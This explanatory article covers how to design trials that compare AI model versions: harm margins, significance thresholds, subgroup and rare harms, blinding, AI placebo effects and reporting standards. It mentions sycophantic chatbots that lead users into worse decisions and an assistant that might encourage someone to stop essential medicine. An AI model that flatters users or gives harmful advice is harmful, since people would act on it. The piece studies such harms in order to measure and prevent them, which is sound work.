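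The current version is the right comparator because the new one would replace it. A harsher comparator could give a different answer, as the trials of agreeable chatbots showed. But if a developer compares each update only with the one before, small losses can add up. Five updates that each lowered users' scores by 2 points would together lower them by 10, although none crossed the 3-point threshold. One practitioner described a similar "boiling frog" problem to Paskov and colleagues, in which gradual changes in the reference point hide a large overall change. To detect such losses, the developer could keep an old version available and add it as a third arm once a year.

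The primary outcome measures people's choices instead of their opinions of the assistant. In the last session, participants consult their assigned version about questions with known answers, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and earn a bonus for each correct choice. The researchers pick questions that people often get wrong at first, because an agreeable assistant is most likely to do harm on those questions. At the three-month follow-up, participants answer similar questions without the assistant, which tests whether they have become worse at working alone. They keep their assigned version until the follow-up, even if the developer has released the new one to everyone else.

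Kelly and colleagues recommend choosing a single primary outcome in advance. A developer worried about three different harms could instead require the new version to pass a test for each. This protects users but blocks more good releases. If the outcomes are unrelated and a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only about a 51% chance of passing all three.

### Five principles and 33 guidelines

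Kelly and colleagues' framework, published in May 2026, takes four kinds of validity from a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell and adds a fifth principle about openness. The table applies each principle to a comparison of two designs.

| Principle | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the trial measure what it claims to measure? | Researchers treat satisfaction with advice as evidence of better decisions |
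| Internal validity | Did the design cause the difference? | One version also replies faster |
| External validity | Which people and settings does the result apply to? | A developer applies results from occasional users to heavy users |
| Statistical conclusion validity | Is the statistical evidence strong enough for the claim? | Researchers with 50 people per arm find no significant difference and report that there is no harm |
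| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can other people check the work? | Researchers do not report the model version or the prompt |

The researchers turn these principles into 33 guidelines, with steps for carrying out each. They wrote the guidelines mainly for trials that give or withhold access to AI, so some need adapting for comparisons of AI designs. For instance, they recommend giving the group without AI a "placeholder" interface with the AI features switched off, so that the two groups are as similar as possible. In a design comparison, researchers can give both groups the same working interface.

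Researchers comparing designs should fix the primary outcome and the smallest effect that matters before they see any data. They should check that the interfaces match, record how much people use the assigned system and, where possible, conceal which version each person has. They should also measure harms the same way in every arm and report them all, including those that are not statistically significant.

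Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves research. They also expect small teams to struggle to meet its requirements. A team with a limited budget would do better to follow the guidelines above thoroughly than to attempt all 33 superficially.

### Showing that a harm is small

In the invented trial, individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 700 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 points on either side of the estimate. The table gives three possible results, where a negative number means people made fewer correct choices with the new version.

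| Estimated change | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −1.6 to 2.6 | Release, because the interval excludes a loss of 3 points |
| −1.5 points | −3.6 to 0.6 | Delay, because the loss could be larger than 3 points |
| −5.5 points | −7.6 to −3.4 | Change the new version, because the loss is larger than 3 points |

The loss of 1.5 points is not statistically significant, so a developer who only checked for significance might release the version. But a trial can be too small to detect a harm. Statisticians instead set a margin, here 3 points, and conclude that a harm is acceptably small only if the whole interval lies on the safe side of it. Kirk and colleagues' result for emotional health, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, would pass with any margin above 0.05.

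A statistically significant harm can also fall within the margin. A much larger trial might find a loss of 1 point, with an interval of −1.6 to −0.4. The new version is then almost certainly a little worse, but the rule permits its release. To show that two versions are interchangeable, a developer needs an equivalence test, in which the interval must exclude large gains as well as large losses. In this example, it must lie between −3 and 3.

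If the two versions are equally good, the trial has about an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point loss. If the new version is actually 1 point worse, that chance falls to about 46%, and the developer would need about 1,570 people per arm to bring it back to 80%. Halving the margin quadruples the required sample, just as halving the effect size does.

Kelly and colleagues tell researchers to set a threshold for practical importance in advance and to consider costs, how many people the system will affect and how critical the task is. No formula can set the threshold, because it is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. If each user makes 100 decisions a year with the system, a loss of 3 percentage points in accuracy means three extra mistakes per person, or 30 million a year among 10 million users. That may be tolerable when people are choosing restaurants but not medicines. People outside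 the product team should help set the threshold, because a higher one makes the product easier to release.

### Whether to use a stricter threshold

Kelly and colleagues recommend a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new causal claims. Early studies set precedents in a young field, so false positives could do lasting damage. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also want researchers to report exact p-values and describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong", instead of treating the threshold as pass or fail.

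Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 with 80% power then takes about 666 people per arm instead of 393, and a trial with 393 per arm has only 50% power.

Suppose a developer tests 100 new versions with 393 people per arm. Ten of the versions lower users' scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and the other 90 have no effect. The table shows the average results. False alarms include only harmless versions that appear harmful.

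| Threshold | Harmful versions detected | Harmful versions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

The stricter threshold prevents about two needless delays but misses three more harmful versions. It is worth using only if a needless delay is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a missed harm. That seems unlikely when a delay lasts a few weeks and the harm could affect millions of people. But if only one version in 100 were harmful, the stricter threshold would be worth using even if a needless delay were only about a seventh as bad as a missed harm.

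The stricter threshold makes most sense for published findings that other researchers and regulators will build on. If a positive result would only lead a developer to pause and run another test, 0.05 is usually better, and an even looser threshold may be reasonable.

Requiring stricter evidence makes a harmful version more likely to pass when the trial has to detect harm, but less likely to pass when the trial has to show that any harm is small. In the invented trial, stricter evidence of a small harm would mean using a 99.5% interval, which is wider and so harder to fit on the safe side of the margin. The developer would then need about 1,184 people per arm instead of about 700.

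Kelly and colleagues' advice on expected effects is harder to apply to design comparisons. They suggest planning for an effect of d = 0.3 to 0.4 when no better estimate exists, and call this conservative. But the clearest differences between Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic and neutral chatbots after three weeks were only about 0.2. A trial planned for an effect of 0.3 at the 0.005 threshold would have 296 people per arm and about a 35% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

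### Harm to a few people

Serious harm to a small share of users may not show up in an average. Suppose the new version raises scores by 1 point for 95% of users and lowers them by 19 points for the other 5%. The average change is zero, so the new version would probably pass the test.

If researchers know who the 5% are, they can find the problem, because each arm of 700 would include about 35 such people, enough to detect a 19-point loss. If they don't know, the only sign is a slightly wider spread of scores with the new version (a standard deviation of about 20.5 instead of 20), which the trial could not reliably detect.

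Researchers therefore need to name the groups they are worried about before the trial and recruit enough people from each. Ruling out a 3-point loss in a subgroup takes as many people as ruling it out in the whole population, so the protocol adds 700 people per arm who rely on the assistant for emotional support. This tests whether the new version harms that group, but testing whether it harms them more than other users requires a larger sample because that is a test of interaction.

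Detecting very rare harms still requires a randomised staged release. If the new version doubled the rate of a severe reaction from one user in 10,000 to two, researchers would need about 235,000 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

A single serious incident still deserves attention during the trial. If an assistant encourages someone to stop taking essential medicine, the developer may be able to find a fault from the conversation and fix it without waiting for a statistical result. Kelly and colleagues also recommend checking whether more people drop out of one arm than another, because uneven dropout can be a sign of harm.

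The developer should not keep checking the main result and stop when it looks bad. With four evenly spaced checks at the 5% threshold, a harmless version would have about a 13% chance of showing a significant difference. In the protocol, participants start in batches, and the committee checks the result once, when half of them have finished. It stops the trial early if the new version is worse and the p-value is below 0.005. If the final analysis uses a threshold of 0.048, the overall chance of a false positive stays at about 5%.

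### Keeping the versions fixed and separate

The developer should freeze both versions for the whole trial, including their system prompts, safety filters and tools. If a dangerous fault needs fixing, the developer can apply the fix to both arms on the same day and record the date.

Outside researchers need the developer's help to test a known, stable version of a model. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that companies guarantee access to a fixed snapshot of a model throughout a study, label every version and configuration clearly, and provide sensitive models through secure research facilities. Researchers may find this cooperation hard to negotiate or sustain. Keeping old models running also takes computing power that a company could use for paying customers.

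Before the trial, raters who don't know which version they are reading should compare the two versions' answers to test questions on agreement with the user, accuracy, tone and length. They should repeat the comparison with conversations from the trial, because real users may bring out differences that the test questions missed. If the new version also makes more factual errors, the developer can still use the trial's result to decide whether to release it, but cannot attribute a loss to agreement alone.

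Participants may also use other assistants. The developer can see how much they use its own product but has to ask them about their use of others. Some practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they favour an "amnesty" at the end of a study, when people can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Excluding everyone who used another assistant could bias the results, because people who disliked their assigned version may be more likely to have done so. Kelly and colleagues therefore recommend keeping everyone in their assigned arm for the main analysis and separately estimating the effect on people who followed the rules.

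### Expectations and blinding

People's expectations of an AI system may change how they perform with it. *AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that researchers at Aalto University in Finland presented in 2024. In it, 64 people had to identify letters that flashed briefly on a screen. Half the time, they read on the screen that an AI system was adapting the pace to their stress levels, and half the time that it was switched off. There was no AI system, and the pace was random throughout. The researchers told one group that the system improved performance and the other that it made performance worse.

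Both groups did very slightly better when they thought the AI was on. They responded in 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and got 90.07% of the letters right instead of 89.35%. By comparison, practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster between the first and second halves of the experiment. The negative description made no clear difference.

It is also uncertain whether expectations caused the improvement. Ten of the 64 people said they had not believed in the AI, and another 27 said they had been partly suspicious, but the gain in speed did not depend on these answers. People answered after learning about the deception, so some may have misremembered. FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, an article from a Finnish AI research centre, says an online replication produced similar results. That replication tested only what people expected, not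 how they performed.

Other experiments suggest that expectations affect people's opinions more reliably than their performance. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), a sham AI system raised people's ratings of their own performance but did not significantly change their error rate. Expectations may still affect some behaviour, since *The placebo effect of human augmentation* reports that people took more risks when they expected a technology to enhance their thinking.

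In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students use an ordinary computer mouse and described it to them in three ways. The students expected to do much better when told that AI was assisting the mouse (about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the plain mouse). A combined measure of their speed and accuracy was nearly the same under all three descriptions (5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second).

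The mouse experiment also shows why a non-significant result can be weak evidence that a design has no effect. Usability ratings fell from 83 out of 100 with the plain mouse to 73 with a version that supposedly read the user's heart rate. One statistical test found a significant difference between the three conditions and another did not. Von Felten and colleagues concluded that the data did not support an effect, but with 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in usability.

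Researchers can reduce expectation effects by blinding, which means concealing who is in which arm. This is easier in a comparison of designs because everyone has an AI. The developer can give both versions the same name and appearance and avoid calling either one "new". Blinding matters because the differences between versions may be subtle, and the FCAI article warns that expectations could exaggerate or hide them. It also warns that companies exploit this effect in their marketing.

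Blinding will not be perfect, because people may notice that their assistant has become friendlier or more agreeable. Researchers can ask participants at the end which version they think they had and how well they expected it to work. But they should not try to remove every effect of expectations. If a friendly tone leads people to expect good advice and accept bad advice, the same thing will happen after release, so the estimate should include it. The estimate should exclude the effect of a "new and improved" label unless the developer plans to use that label.

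Researchers can also blind the people who grade answers and analyse the data. In the invented trial, an outside team receives the results with the versions labelled X and Y, and runs the pre-registered analysis before learning which version is new.

### Reporting, checking and sharing

Kelly and colleagues describe four levels of openness. At the first, researchers disclose what they did, including the exact model and prompts. At the second, they share their data, code and materials. At the third, an independent party verifies that these are complete and that the code produces the reported results. At the highest level, other researchers test whether the findings hold when they repeat the analysis, analyse the same data in other reasonable ways, or rerun the study with new participants.

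Reanalysing a study's data and repeating the study with new data can produce different results. Kelly and colleagues cite research on the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numerical estimate. In replications with new data, effects were typically less than half the original size. A developer should therefore be cautious about a result just inside the margin, since another reasonable analysis could put it outside.

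Full sharing is difficult because users' conversations are private. The developer in the example could publish anonymous scores, the analysis code and the prompts, and let outside researchers study the conversations under supervision. Some practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they favour tiered access, a similar system in which more trusted readers see more sensitive details.

Medicine already has a reporting standard for AI trials. CONSORT-AI, published in September 2020, adds 14 items to the 37 in CONSORT, the usual checklist for reports of randomised trials. The new items include the version of the algorithm, how people interacted with it and what errors it made. CONSORT-AI helps readers judge a trial but is much less useful for designing one. Kelly and colleagues also point out that it assumes a medical setting and a system that doesn't change.

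Compliance with CONSORT-AI looks good overall but is poor on some of the details that matter most. Among 65 medical AI trials published after the guideline appeared, the median report met 90% of its items. But only 20% of the reports gave the algorithm's version, 31% gave access to the full protocol and 42% said whether others could obtain the AI system or its code. Readers cannot interpret a comparison of two versions of a system without knowing which versions were tested.

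Only ten of the 65 reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI. These met a median of 96% of its items, compared with 84% for reports that mentioned no guideline. Careful researchers may be more likely to use a checklist, so the checklist may not have caused the whole difference. Only three of the 52 journals that published the trials required or recommended CONSORT-AI, so journals could do much more to encourage its use.

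These medical trials also rarely compared designs. Only one had more than two arms, and it compared exercise coaching by a smart-speaker chatbot, coaching by text message, and a control condition. Two of the 65 trials were double-blind, and 18 reports gave no details of blinding.

Results would be easier to compare across trials if researchers used the same tasks. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that groups of organisations build shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost of developing and testing them. Researchers might then settle on what is easy to measure instead of what matters. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, so a library would need a supply of unpublished ones.

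Paskov and colleagues argue that governments and charitable funders should pay for shared facilities and for trials that cover several companies' models, because no single organisation has a strong incentive to do so. A publicly funded trial could, for example, test all the assistants against the same margin for harm, which would stop each company from choosing a margin that its own product could meet.
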